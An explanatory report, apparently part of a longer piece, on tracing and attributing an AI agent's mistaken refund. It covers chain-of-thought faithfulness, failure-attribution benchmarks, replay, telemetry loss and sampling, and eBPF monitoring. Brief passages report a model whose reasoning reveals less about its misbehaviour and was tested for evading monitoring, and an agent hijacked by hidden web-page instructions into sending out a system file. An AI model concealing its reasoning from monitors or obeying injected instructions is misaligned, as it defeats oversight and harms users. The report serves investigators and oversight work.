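Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a "chain of thought", and often call models trained to write long ones "reasoning models". OpenTelemetry has an attribute for the number of reasoning tokens, so a trace without content may show that the model wrote 300 tokens of reasoning before it picked the order, but not the reasoning itself.

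Suppose the shop did record the text, and it reads, "There are two orders. The customer probably means the recent one." An insurer who relied on this text as an explanation would conclude that the model had made a poor guess of its own, because the text doesn't mention the help article.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used. That reasoning is hard to observe directly, so researchers use three main methods to look for signs of a mismatch.

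- **Adding a hint.** Researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that mattered. The help article would have acted in much the same way.
- **Asking contradictory questions.** A model might get the question "Is order A older than order B?" and, separately, "Is order B older than order A?" If it answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments is wrong and may have been written to fit the answer.
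- **Changing the reasoning.** Researchers cut the text short, insert a mistake or rephrase it, and then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same after someone has removed half of the reasoning, the model probably didn't need that half.

Reasoning models tend to do better on these tests than other models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* finds them generally more faithful, though not entirely so. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result for the reasoning models QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. It notes that the experiment used only one set of exam questions, MMLU, and only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. A shop can't infer much from that experiment about how an agent explains its choice between two orders.

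The review also describes faithfulness as depending on the combination of model, task and reasoning. A good score for a model therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular piece of its reasoning is faithful. The insurer can infer little from average scores about whether the one text it has on this refund is faithful.

What a trace shows also depends on which text the shop records. A reasoning model produces reasoning and a final answer, which may include its own explanation. *Lie to Me* cites work by Xiong and colleagues suggesting that the reasoning may be more faithful than the visible output. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also studies the gap between the two, in models whose weights are public. Any explanation the support agent gave the customer for refunding order 5530 is probably weaker evidence than the reasoning before model call 2.

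Operators can't always record an agent's reasoning, because some providers return only a summary of it. The summary may leave out the sentence that mentioned the help article. An investigator would then have to ask the provider for the original reasoning, if the provider still has it.

### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

Researchers call reasoning monitorable when it mentions what a reader needs to catch problems, even if it doesn't describe everything that went on in the model. According to *Lie to Me*, a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves key factors out of its reasoning, and monitorability differs sharply between model families. For example, the sentence about the recent order may be accurate, since the model did choose that order for being recent, but it leaves out where that preference came from.

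Newer models can be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought compared with earlier models. On one measure, Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

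*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested this under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, in which it gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

These tests look for misbehaviour, and the refund was an honest mistake, so the result may not carry over. The agent might still explain its choice of order as openly as before. Even so, the finding is a reason for caution about relying on reasoning text as a record. If the shop moved its support agent to a new model, the trace could keep exactly the same spans and attributes while the reasoning text, its most informative part, became less informative, and no check of the trace's format would detect the change. An investigator should at least find out which model answered and look up what its developer has published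 about that version.

### What imperfect reasoning can still tell an investigator

Some researchers think the criticism of reasoning text has gone too far. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2025 post by Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Going by its title, they argue that a chain of thought may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness". OpenAI's experience supports this to some extent. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI has said that monitoring chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. Several of its researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, also co-wrote a 2025 paper in which they described the method as valuable but "fragile". OpenAI said it would deploy its new model with additional monitoring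 of this kind, so it evidently still expects the text to be useful.

Both sides can be right, because they have different uses in mind. A monitor that catches half of all bad actions is worth running if the alternative is to catch none. An engineer at the shop can also work with unreliable reasoning. If the text mentions the help article, she can remove the article, run some test refunds and see whether the mistake goes away. If the lead is false, she has lost an hour. The insurer has to decide who pays for the $432 the customer shouldn't have received, and may have no way to run such a test.

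A mention in the model's reasoning is generally better evidence for the insurer than an omission. If the reasoning quotes the article's advice, the article was almost certainly in the model's context, and the insurer can check this against the recorded input. But the model may have followed the article without mentioning it, so an omission doesn't prove that the article was harmless.

The difficulty of the task probably matters too. It is hard for a model to combine twenty figures correctly without writing down intermediate results. It can choose between two orders without writing anything, so whatever it writes about that choice is more likely to be optional.

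For this choice, the shop could avoid the problem with a rule in code that the payment must match the amount the customer asked for. *Lie to Me* describes a similar idea, translating the reasoning into symbolic form, which avoids the question of faithfulness for structured tasks but doesn't work for open-ended ones. Comparing two amounts is a highly structured task. If the program recorded both amounts and the result on a span, an outsider could check the decision without trusting any explanation from the model. The model would still have to find the amount in the customer's message, and the rule wouldn't help if the customer hadn't given one.

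## How well faults can be located from agent traces

Researchers now measure how well people and models can locate faults in agent runs. The task, which they call failure attribution, is to identify from the record of a failed run which agent was responsible and at which step the run went wrong. For the refund, that means picking one of nine spans.

### What counts as the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by asking what would have happened without it. Take a failed run *τ* and replace the mistake that agent *i* made at step *t* with a correct action. Everything before *t* stays the same, and the later actions change as needed to be correct too. If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and *τ*(*i,t*) is the corrected run, then:

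```
Δ(i,t) = 1   if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0
Δ(i,t) = 0   otherwise
```

A mistake is decisive if Δ is 1. A run can contain several such mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues then choose the earliest.

In the refund, model call 2 requested approval for order 5530. This error is decisive because the shop would have paid 48 dollars if the request had listed order 5521 and the later steps had been correct. The policy agent's approval also fits the definition, because a refusal followed by correct actions would have led to the right refund. Model call 3, which requested the payment, fits it too. An investigator who follows the rule of choosing the earliest such step would mark model call 2 and the support agent. That rule is a convention for getting a single answer, and here it leaves out the policy agent, whose job was to catch such mistakes.

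### The 2025 benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and the other, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of the labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then had GPT-4o read the logs in different ways. It named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases when it read the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2 per cent when it read one step at a time. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would score about 21 per cent for the agent and 12 per cent for the step, so GPT-4o barely beat chance at finding the step. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better.

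The answers were more useful when added up over many runs. Every method correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often. That helps an engineer decide what to fix first, but it doesn't help an insurer explain a single refund.

Who&When uses conversation logs, whereas *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format with OpenInference attributes, containing 1,987 spans. Annotators marked 841 errors and recorded the span identifier, category, evidence and estimated impact of each. Models have to find all the errors in a trace, including harmless ones, so *TRAIL* doesn't directly measure whether they can find the decisive one.

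The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.6 per cent for locating errors in traces of research tasks, and 18.3 per cent when it also had to categorise them correctly. For programming tasks, it scored 23.8 and 5 per cent. The models tested date from early 2025, and current models may do much better.

MAST, also from 2025, is a taxonomy of what goes wrong in multi-agent systems. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes it as covering 14 failure modes across more than 1,600 traces. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) list its three groups as problems with the specification, misalignment between agents, and problems with verifying the task. MAST labels whole runs, not individual steps. The refund would probably count as a verification failure, which is a fair description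 but doesn't locate the fault in the trace.

### Why the step is harder to find than the agent

A trace has fewer agents than steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) calls agent accuracy a coarser measure than step accuracy, because a model that picks the wrong step can still name the right agent. In the refund trace, most spans belong to the support agent, so a guess at the faulty step would usually point to that agent.

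The faulty step is harder to find in longer traces. In Who&When's longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three reading methods had close to zero accuracy at identifying it. Raw OpenTelemetry traces are longer still, since they also contain identifiers, timings and repeated message histories. TRAIL's research traces average about 287,000 tokens, and the longest has 7.5 million. Its programming traces were too long for the input of three of the eight models that Deshpande and colleagues tested.

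Given a whole Magentic-One log at once, GPT-4o identified the exact faulty step in about 4 per cent of cases, but came within five steps of it in 43 per cent. That could save an engineer a lot of reading in a log of 100 steps, but less in a log of 17, where five steps either way covers most of the run.

An error may also surface several steps after it happens. *DeFA* (2026) describes a Who&When example in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the system outputs the resulting wrong count at step 19. The annotators marked step 16 as the error. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that other agents may also repeat a false claim, so that several records contain the same error but only one is its source.

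There is also no dependable rule about where in a trace to look. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early, whereas *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) finds that they often fall in the middle or later part of its 486 failed runs.

Sometimes there is no single right answer about which step caused a failure. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked three experts to mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 logs. The experts differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts that it starts by writing code. *TRAJDEBUG* reports more agreement, with at least two of three annotators choosing the same label in 98.2 per cent of customer-service runs and 91.9 per cent of programming runs. Both findings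 can be true, because agreement between two of three annotators is a much easier standard to meet than unanimity.

According to In and colleagues, models score low on Who&When mostly because it accepts only one answer. When the researchers sampled a model several times, its answers covered different experts' views. This probably explains some of the low scores, but it can't explain all of them, because scores near zero on the longest logs suggest that the models also failed to follow what happened.

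### Results from 2026

Scores on Who&When have risen. In *FALAT*, Rafi and Kim (2026) follow the dependencies between steps, then judge whether correcting a candidate step would be enough to save the run. Their best configurations find the faulty step in 46 per cent of failures from the algorithm-generated systems and 29.1 per cent of those from Magentic-One. Zhang and colleagues' best result for Magentic-One was 13.8 per cent, with o1.

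Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a larger successor. Its makers took successful runs, injected one error into each, and kept the 12,326 that failed as a result, so the faulty step is known in advance (*ReCast*, 2026). Duan and colleagues' RecordRoute, a simple ranking program rather than a language model, learns from labelled failures which words and word fragments tend to appear in the faulty step. It finds the exact step in 90.86 per cent of Who&When Pro's text runs. When trained and tested in the same way on TraceElephant, a set of 218 failures that agents produced on their own, it finds 27.06 per cent.

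*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) helps explain the gap. In one part of Who&When Pro, a text game with 311 failed runs, the agent's recorded reasoning nearly always stops at the injected error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, is right 99.7 per cent of the time. Xu and Gao also trained a classifier that found every error, even though it looks at each step alone and can't check it against the rest of the run. Language models without special training didn't rely on where the reasoning stopped, and they scored below 60 per cent.

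| Failures | Origin | Model or method | Correct step | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | Natural | FALAT, best configuration | 46.0% | Rafi and Kim |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Natural | FALAT, best configuration | 29.1% | Rafi and Kim |
| TraceElephant | Natural | RecordRoute | 27.06% | Duan and colleagues |
| AFTraj, 55 runs | Natural | GPT-4.1; DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% each | Xu and Gao |
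| AFTraj, 108 runs | Injected | GPT-4.1; DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.1%; 63.9% | Xu and Gao |
| Who&When Pro, text game | Injected | GPT-4.1; Claude Sonnet 5; o3 | 58.8%; 57.2%; 56.3% | Xu and Gao |
| Who&When Pro, all text runs | Injected | RecordRoute | 90.86% | Duan and colleagues |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. In AFTraj, for example, a model reads the run bit by bit and has to flag a failure as it reads. But the natural failures are the better guide to a case like the refund, and on those the best methods here miss the exact step about half the time or more.

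### Replay with one change

All of these scores compare an answer with a label. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. They point out that the MAST study often found verification failures in runs that succeeded. To support a claim about cause, someone has to restore the system to the moment before the suspected step, change one thing and let the agent continue.

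Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark on this idea, set in the simulated back office of an online shop whose agents issue refunds and cancel orders. A model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The software repeats the recorded actions up to that step and checks that every result matches the original exactly. It then carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues from there, five times. As a control, which Canale and Soulis call a placebo, the software also repeats the agent's original action and lets it continue five times. The score is the difference:

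```
causal repair = success rate with the replacement
              − success rate with the original action
```

Without the control, a model would get credit for runs in which the agent simply recovered by itself.

The test covered 13 models and 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth, although the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. More important here, a leading model can repair roughly half of these failures with one action.

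A model that finds good repairs after a run may still be poor at preventing failures during one. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing finished runs but the weakest of five models at stepping in during a run, when it didn't know whether the run would fail.

The conditions were favourable because the simulated shop always responds to the same action in the same way, and Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat. They also note that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause. A model might therefore receive a full score for making the policy agent refuse the 480 dollars without identifying the mistake in model call 2.

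### Replaying the refund

To test whether model call 2 was decisive, an investigator would restore the shop's system to the moment after the lookup returned the two orders. She would then let the agent continue in two sets of runs, one with the model's request replaced by a request for approval of order 5521, and the other with the original request for order 5530. If 19 of 20 runs in the first set ended with a refund of 48 dollars, and only one of 20 in the second, the causal repair would be 95 minus 5, or 90 percentage points. That would be strong evidence that this step decided the outcome.

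It doesn't explain why the model chose order 5530. To find out, she would have the model choose again, with and without the help article that recommended the most recent order. If it picks order 5530 in 16 of 20 runs with the article and two of 20 without it, the article very likely caused the mistake. If it picks the right order nearly every time in both sets, the original mistake was rare, and replay can't reveal much more about its cause.

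She needs a stand-in for the payment tool, or every run could pay out real money. She can reuse recorded results only for the steps before the change. Nobody asked the policy agent about order 5521 in the original run, so the trace contains no reply to reuse. To get one, she needs the supplier's agent as it was that day. The test also works only if the shop had content capture turned on.

### Why replay is inexact

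A run restored from a perfect copy of the recorded state may still differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. They saved 24 states and restored each one with the same random seed. Nine of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and 20 diverged when the failure rate was 20 per cent.

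The saved states were identical down to the byte, but they lacked the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every run matched. Before that fix, the restored copies had agreed with each other in all 24 states, so an investigator who compared the replays only with each other would have wrongly concluded that they were accurate. Checking only the final outcomes wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because they matched the original in every case.

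A real refund has more sources of variation, because the order database changes, the supplier updates its agent and the model's answers vary. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say exact replay may be unavailable for models on a provider's servers. An investigator can instead run each version many times, including a set of runs with nothing changed, and compare how often each outcome occurs. The investigator can then say that a change made the overpayment much less likely, but not that it would certainly have prevented this one.

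The change must also fit the state of the world. If she restores the system after the payment and edits the history to say that the shop paid 48 dollars, the agent will see a conversation that contradicts the shop's accounts. That situation could not occur, so the agent's behaviour in it is weak evidence about its behaviour in the real one.

### Injecting faults on purpose

In fault injection, engineers cause a failure deliberately and watch what follows, rather than starting from one that has already happened, as in replay. Seyedghorban and colleagues built llmmas-otel, which adds OpenTelemetry tracing to an existing multi-agent system and can inject faults at the points it traces. It can delay or drop a message between agents, make a tool time out, or return a malformed answer from a model. The affected span keeps its place in the trace and gains attributes such as `llmmas.fault.injected`,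 so engineers can compare a faulty run with a normal one span by span.

The researchers added a one-second delay at a single point and measured how much longer the whole task took. In a demonstration with two agents, delaying a model call added 1.05 seconds on average. In ChatDev, a larger system that writes software, the same delay added 48.1 seconds on average, with a median of 13.9 seconds. ChatDev's agents can take different steps each time, so some of the extra time may be ordinary variation between runs.

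The shop could use such a tool to test whether its trace would show that a message to the policy agent was lost, and whether the support agent would then pay anyway. Reproducing the mistaken refund requires a different kind of fault, because the model's request was well formed but named the wrong order. The tool's standard faults don't include this kind, but developers can add their own. The shop could then swap the two order numbers and count how often the policy agent detects the error.

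### Attaching scores to spans

An operator can also have software evaluate the steps of a run and store the results in the trace as `gen_ai.evaluation.result` events. If the shop compared every payment with the amount the customer requested, the event on the refund's payment span might carry the label "mismatch". An engineer could then find that trace among thousands.

A score on the root span shows only that the run went badly, so scoring individual steps is more useful. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes AgentRx, a method that has a model write rules a correct run should follow, checks every step against them, and gives the list of violations to a second model. For the refund, a rule that the order must match the requested amount would first fail at model call 2.

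A model's score is a fallible judgment, and the 2026 results show how often such judgments are wrong about which step failed. An insurer would want to know which evaluator and version produced the score, and whether it ran before the payment or after the complaint. The timing matters because a warning the shop had before it paid is evidence of what the shop knew, while a label added a month later is only another interpretation of the trace.

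### From a located step to responsibility

A located fault is a hypothesis about the cause, and asking for one can mislead. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and set 12 aside because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. A model that has to name an agent and a step will do so in those runs too. *DeFA* usefully checks whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. If the lookup had returned only the 480-dollar order, the model could hardly have picked the right one, and the shop's database would be the more likely cause.

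Experts often disagree, so an insurer shouldn't rely on one reviewer or one model. The method used by In and colleagues, which ranks steps by the share of annotators who marked them, would also suit a disputed payment. All the reviewers might mark model call 2, while only some mark the policy agent's approval. The report should include both steps, with the reviewers' reasons, because the disagreement is partly about what the policy agent was supposed to check.

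Replay can narrow the dispute without settling it. Suppose the shop pays the right amount when the investigator either corrects model call 2 or makes the policy agent refuse. Both the shop's agent and the supplier's agent could then have prevented the overpayment, and how to divide the 432 dollars depends on what the two companies had agreed. The manager who allowed unapproved payments isn't among the candidates, because the trace has no span for that decision.

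## How records go missing

Nobody at the shop approved the refund, but the trace would look the same if a manager had approved it and the span recording the approval had been lost before reaching storage.

### From creation to storage

When the support agent calls the payment tool, OpenTelemetry's library creates a span and adds attributes to it. Once the call ends, the library puts the span in a queue. An exporter sends queued spans in batches, usually to a collector, which forwards them to storage. A span can be lost at any of these stages. The defaults in this table come from OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for its libraries.

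| Stage | How the record disappears | Default | Sign of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creation | The sampler rejects the span | Keep every trace the program starts; otherwise copy the caller's decision | None in the trace |
| Recording | The span has too many events or links | 128 of each | A count of dropped items |
| Queue | The queue is full | 2,048 spans | A metric, if the operator switched it on |
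| Waiting for export | The program crashes | Export every 5 seconds, or once 512 spans are waiting | Sometimes spans whose parent is missing |
| Export | The receiver doesn't answer | Cancel after 30 seconds | Errors in the program's own log, if it writes them |
| Collector | It runs out of memory or its queue overflows | Depends on the setup | The collector's counters |
| Storage | The retention period ends | Depends on the operator or vendor | None, unless someone keeps a list of deletions |

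The limits on a single span are easy to overlook. The shop's nightly payment run needed 300 links to connect one batch of payments to the requests that led to it. With the default limit of 128, the library may discard the other 172. It must make the number of dropped links available to the exporter and should log a message, at most once per span. An investigator may learn that 172 links are missing, but not which customers they belonged to. The operator can raise the limit. A separate limit applies to the span's own attributes.

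The queue causes more serious losses. The shop's program writes eight spans per refund (the policy agent's model call belongs to the supplier), so 256 refunds fill it. Only one export can run at a time, so if the collector stops responding, a dozen refunds a second will fill the queue before the export times out after 30 seconds. Once the queue is full, the library drops new spans, whether they record a payment or a routine model call.

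Some missing spans are easier to detect than others. If the shop loses the root span, seven others refer to a parent that isn't there, which any tracing tool can detect. The payment span has no children in the shop's own records, so the tree still looks complete without it.

Developers can make the program wait for space in the queue instead. Debian's *batch_span_processor.go*, a copy of the queue's Go code, has a `BlockOnQueueFull` option for this. But then a stalled monitoring service could hold up refunds. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance* recommends a longer queue of 4,096 to 8,192 spans in production. A longer queue can handle longer stalls, but a crash can destroy more spans because they are kept in memory.

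Even a program that produces few spans can have five seconds' worth of finished ones waiting to be exported. If the shop's program crashes two seconds after making a payment, the payment span will probably be lost. An orderly shutdown exports whatever is waiting. A program can also request an immediate export, but OpenTelemetry advises developers to do this only when absolutely necessary, for example on cloud services that may suspend a program after each request. For payments, the shop would be safer saving a short record in its own database before it calls the tool, so that after a crash it would at least know the agent had been about to pay.

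Instrumentation that starts after the application or its framework may record only part of the data, or none, according to Elastic's *No application-level telemetry visible in Kibana*.

The collector can lose spans from many programs at once. Dynatrace, a maker of monitoring tools, warns that collectors can drop data when memory runs short or a queue overflows. The blog post *OpenTelemetry Collector* points out that losses are therefore heaviest during the worst incidents, when load is highest. An agent stuck in a loop could cause such losses by itself, because each repeated step writes more spans.

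Stored records are also deleted eventually. When several companies hold parts of one execution chain, the shortest retention period determines how long anyone can reconstruct all of it. If the payment company keeps its traces for a year, the shop for 90 days and the supplier for 14 days, the full record of the refund lasts two weeks. The customer who was overpaid has no reason to complain, so the shop might not discover the mistake until it closes its quarterly accounts.

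### Head sampling

Sampling discards traces on purpose. In head sampling, the program decides at the start of a trace whether to keep it. OpenTelemetry's sampler can base this decision on the new span's name, kind, initial attributes and links, along with the trace identifier and any parent span. In the refund example, the program decides before the model has read the customer's message, so the decision can't depend on what the agent later does.

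By default, OpenTelemetry keeps every trace that a program starts itself. For a trace that arrives from elsewhere, it follows the caller's sampled flag, the `01` at the end of `traceparent`. This is sensible within one company but awkward between companies. If the payment server joins the shop's trace and the shop has left the flag off, the payment server's library discards its own spans too, so the shop controls whether the payment company has a trace. The shop could also set the flag on every request, and the payment company would have to pay for the storage. The payment company can avoid both problems by changing its sampling rule for outside callers, or by starting its own trace with a link to the shop's.

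Many operators keep a fixed share of traces, *p*. OpenTelemetry's newer sampler for this purpose, `ProbabilitySampler`, compares part of the trace identifier with a threshold:

```
R = the last 7 bytes of the trace identifier, read as a number
T = (1 − p) × 2^56

keep the trace if R ≥ T
```

The refund's trace identifier ends in `047ae6c95d3f20`, so *R* is about 1.75 per cent of 2^56. If the shop keeps one trace in ten, *T* is 90 per cent of 2^56 and the program discards the refund's trace. The program would keep it only if the shop kept about 98.25 per cent of traces or more.

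Because the result depends only on the identifier and the rate, two programs with the same rate keep the same traces, and a program with a higher rate keeps all of those plus others. The older sampler, `TraceIdRatioBased`, was supposed to work this way, but OpenTelemetry never specified its exact algorithm. Libraries in different languages can therefore produce different results for the same identifier and save only parts of a trace. OpenTelemetry has deprecated it, but the replacement still has Development status.

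### When an investigation needs several traces

A single trace survives with probability *p*. If an investigation needs *k* traces, and each had its own independent sampling decision, the chance that all of them survive is:

```
P(all k traces survive) = p^k
```

Suppose the shop, the supplier and the payment company each start their own trace for every refund and independently keep one trace in ten. Only one refund in a thousand (0.1³) would then have all three traces. To have all three for 95 per cent of refunds, each company would have to keep more than 98 per cent of its traces.

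The same problem arises inside the shop. The help article that misled the model was in a trace from the day before the refund, so the investigator needs both traces. If the shop keeps each trace with a one-in-ten chance, independently of the others, she will have both in one case out of a hundred.

A joined trace improves the odds to one in ten if everyone follows the shop's decision. For separate traces, the shop could use OpenTelemetry's explicit randomness feature, which lets a program supply its own value of *R* in `tracestate`. If the shop computed that value from the conversation identifier, it would keep or discard all the traces of a conversation together. This wouldn't save more conversations, but the ones it saved would be complete.

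Agent operators have also inherited the practice of sampling traces from much larger systems. The first production version of Dapper kept, on average, one trace in 1,024. If a refund were spread across three traces, each sampled independently at that rate, all three would be kept for about one refund in a billion.

### Tail sampling

In tail sampling, a collector waits until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it, so it can base the decision on anything that happened during the task. A typical policy might be to keep every trace with an error, every trace that took longer than 30 seconds, and 5 per cent of the rest.

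These rules would probably discard the refund's trace. No span has the status Error, and the whole task might take ten seconds, so the trace counts as an ordinary success, and the rules discard 95 per cent of those. The stored traces therefore show mostly crashes and delays, and few mistakes that raise no error. An auditor who studied only those traces would underestimate how often the agent pays the wrong amount.

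The shop can fix this by adding a rule that keeps every trace containing `execute_tool issue_refund`. A rule for refunds above 100 dollars would store less, but the collector can apply it only if the shop records the amount. Head sampling can achieve something similar by keeping every trace from the support agent, since the shop knows at the start which agent is running. In OpenTelemetry's example of a rule-based sampler, a web shop keeps every checkout trace, no health checks and 10 per cent of everything else.

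Agents make tail sampling harder in other ways. The collector has to hold each trace in memory until it decides whether to keep it, and agent traces are large. At four characters per token, the average research trace in TRAIL is a little over a megabyte of text, so 10,000 unfinished traces of that size would take up more than 11 gigabytes. The end of a trace is also hard to detect. If a manager takes a day to confirm a payment, a collector that waits only a few minutes will decide before the payment happens.

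### Why engineers sample, and the cost of keeping everything

Sampling works well for its intended purpose. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and 1 per cent of them are slow. A random tenth of the traces gives an estimate of that share with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. Even at Dapper's rate, which leaves about 977 traces, the standard error is only about 0.3 points. An engineer will also find plenty of slow requests to examine, and it doesn't matter to her which ones they are.

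Random sampling can be enough for some kinds of oversight. A regulator could estimate how often the agent refunds the wrong order from a few thousand traces, but the insurer needs one particular trace.

Vendors and engineers often argue against keeping everything. CNCF's *The signal in the storm* (2025) warns that more telemetry can create an illusion of control while making a system harder to understand. In TechRadar's *The next evolution of observability starts with telemetry*, a vice president at Dynatrace points to the rising cost of storage and processing, and recommends filtering data before it reaches the main systems. Both are concerned with engineers who must find a fault quickly among too many signals, a problem that an investigator with a date and an order number doesn't have.

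Tracing a small agent costs little. The inputs to the refund's four model calls total about 11 kilobytes of text, and 20 kilobytes is a generous estimate for the whole trace. A million such refunds a month would produce 20 gigabytes. Buildkite's *See what's happening inside your tests with test traces* gives one current price for traces of software tests. The plan includes 10 gigabytes a month, and each further gigabyte costs $0.50. At that price, the shop would pay $5 a month on top of the plan.

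Longer tasks cost much more to record. A hundred-step task that resends its history at each step can produce about 10 megabytes of records. A company running 100,000 of these a month would produce a terabyte, which would cost $495 at the same price. Services that keep searchable agent traces for years may charge far more. If this is too expensive, a company could keep full traces only for agents that can spend money or can delete or send things, and keep a sample of the rest.

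### Actions that never had a span

The losses described so far affect spans that a program tried to create. If nobody instrumented the payment tool, its calls produce no spans, so the count of dropped spans doesn't go up. Coding agents often cause this problem. Their trace may contain one span for a shell command that runs a script, but none for the script's own actions, such as deleting files or downloading and starting a program.

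The operating system can detect these actions because every program has to go through it to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. On Linux, eBPF lets an operator attach small programs to these events inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, without changing the agent's code. Before running one of these small programs, the kernel checks that it is safe and will finish.

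Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, used eBPF to record both what an agent's model writes and what the agent's machine then does. Their system works in four steps:

1. It attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL. There it can read the prompts and replies as plain text.
2. It records kernel events such as starting a program, opening a file and making a connection. A filter keeps only events from the agent and the programs it started, directly or indirectly.
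3. It matches the model's replies to these events. It uses the family tree of programs, a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after each reply, and names that appear in both, such as a file or a web address.
4. It gives the combined record to a second language model, which looks for suspicious behaviour and explains what it found.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much this slowed down Claude Code on three programming tasks, with three runs each with and without AgentSight:

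| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9 per cent. The individual figures are rough because there were only three runs and the model's response time varies, but they suggest that the overhead is low enough for everyday use.

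The researchers also describe three case studies. In the first, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which the second model flagged as inconsistent with the agent's task. In the second, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. In the third, six coding agents working on one project delayed each other by locking files. The cases show that the method can reveal activity outside the agent's own code, but three are too few to show how many attacks it would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm.

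The matching step is also less certain than Zheng and colleagues suggest when they write that it can "definitively establish causal relationships". An event that follows a reply by 200 milliseconds may have another cause, especially if one program runs several agents at once. A matching file name is better evidence than timing alone.

### OpenTelemetry's eBPF instrumentation

OpenTelemetry's own eBPF tool reached version 1.0.0 on 30 October 2026. According to OpenTelemetry (2026), it records metrics and traces from running Linux programs without changes to their source code, and combines eBPF with methods specific to each programming language's runtime. It recognises several kinds of traffic, including some generative AI protocols. It runs only on Linux, normally with kernel 5.8 or later.

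The tool can't always connect what it records into one trace. When OpenTelemetry announced the tool's first release in 2025, it could join traces well for web requests in Go, Python and several other languages, but not for programs that pass work between threads in complicated ways. An agent that runs many tool calls in parallel may well work this way.

It can also disturb the program it observes. Coralogix's *release notes* describe bugs fixed in 2026. In one, the tool could write a `traceparent` into an unrelated encrypted connection, which might then break. Another affected text passing between programs and could interfere with shell commands, a particular concern for coding agents. An investigator who relies on these records should know which version was running.

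Operating-system capture answers different questions from the agent's own spans:

| Question | Spans from the agent's code | Capture from the operating system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did a script that the agent started delete a file? | Only if someone instrumented the script | Yes, if the tool records file operations |
| Did the program contact the payment company? | Yes, if the payment tool has a span | Yes |
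| Which order did the model pick? | Yes, with content capture | Only if the tool can read the decrypted traffic |
| Was that the order the customer meant? | No | No |
| What did the supplier's policy agent do? | No | No, because it runs on another company's machines |

OpenTelemetry tells developers to use ordinary instrumentation when they need custom spans, application-specific attributes or business events. A refund is a business event, but it appears in the operating system as a message to a web server, much like a request for an order's status. Tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as a built-in web search, don't appear in the shop's operating system as separate actions.

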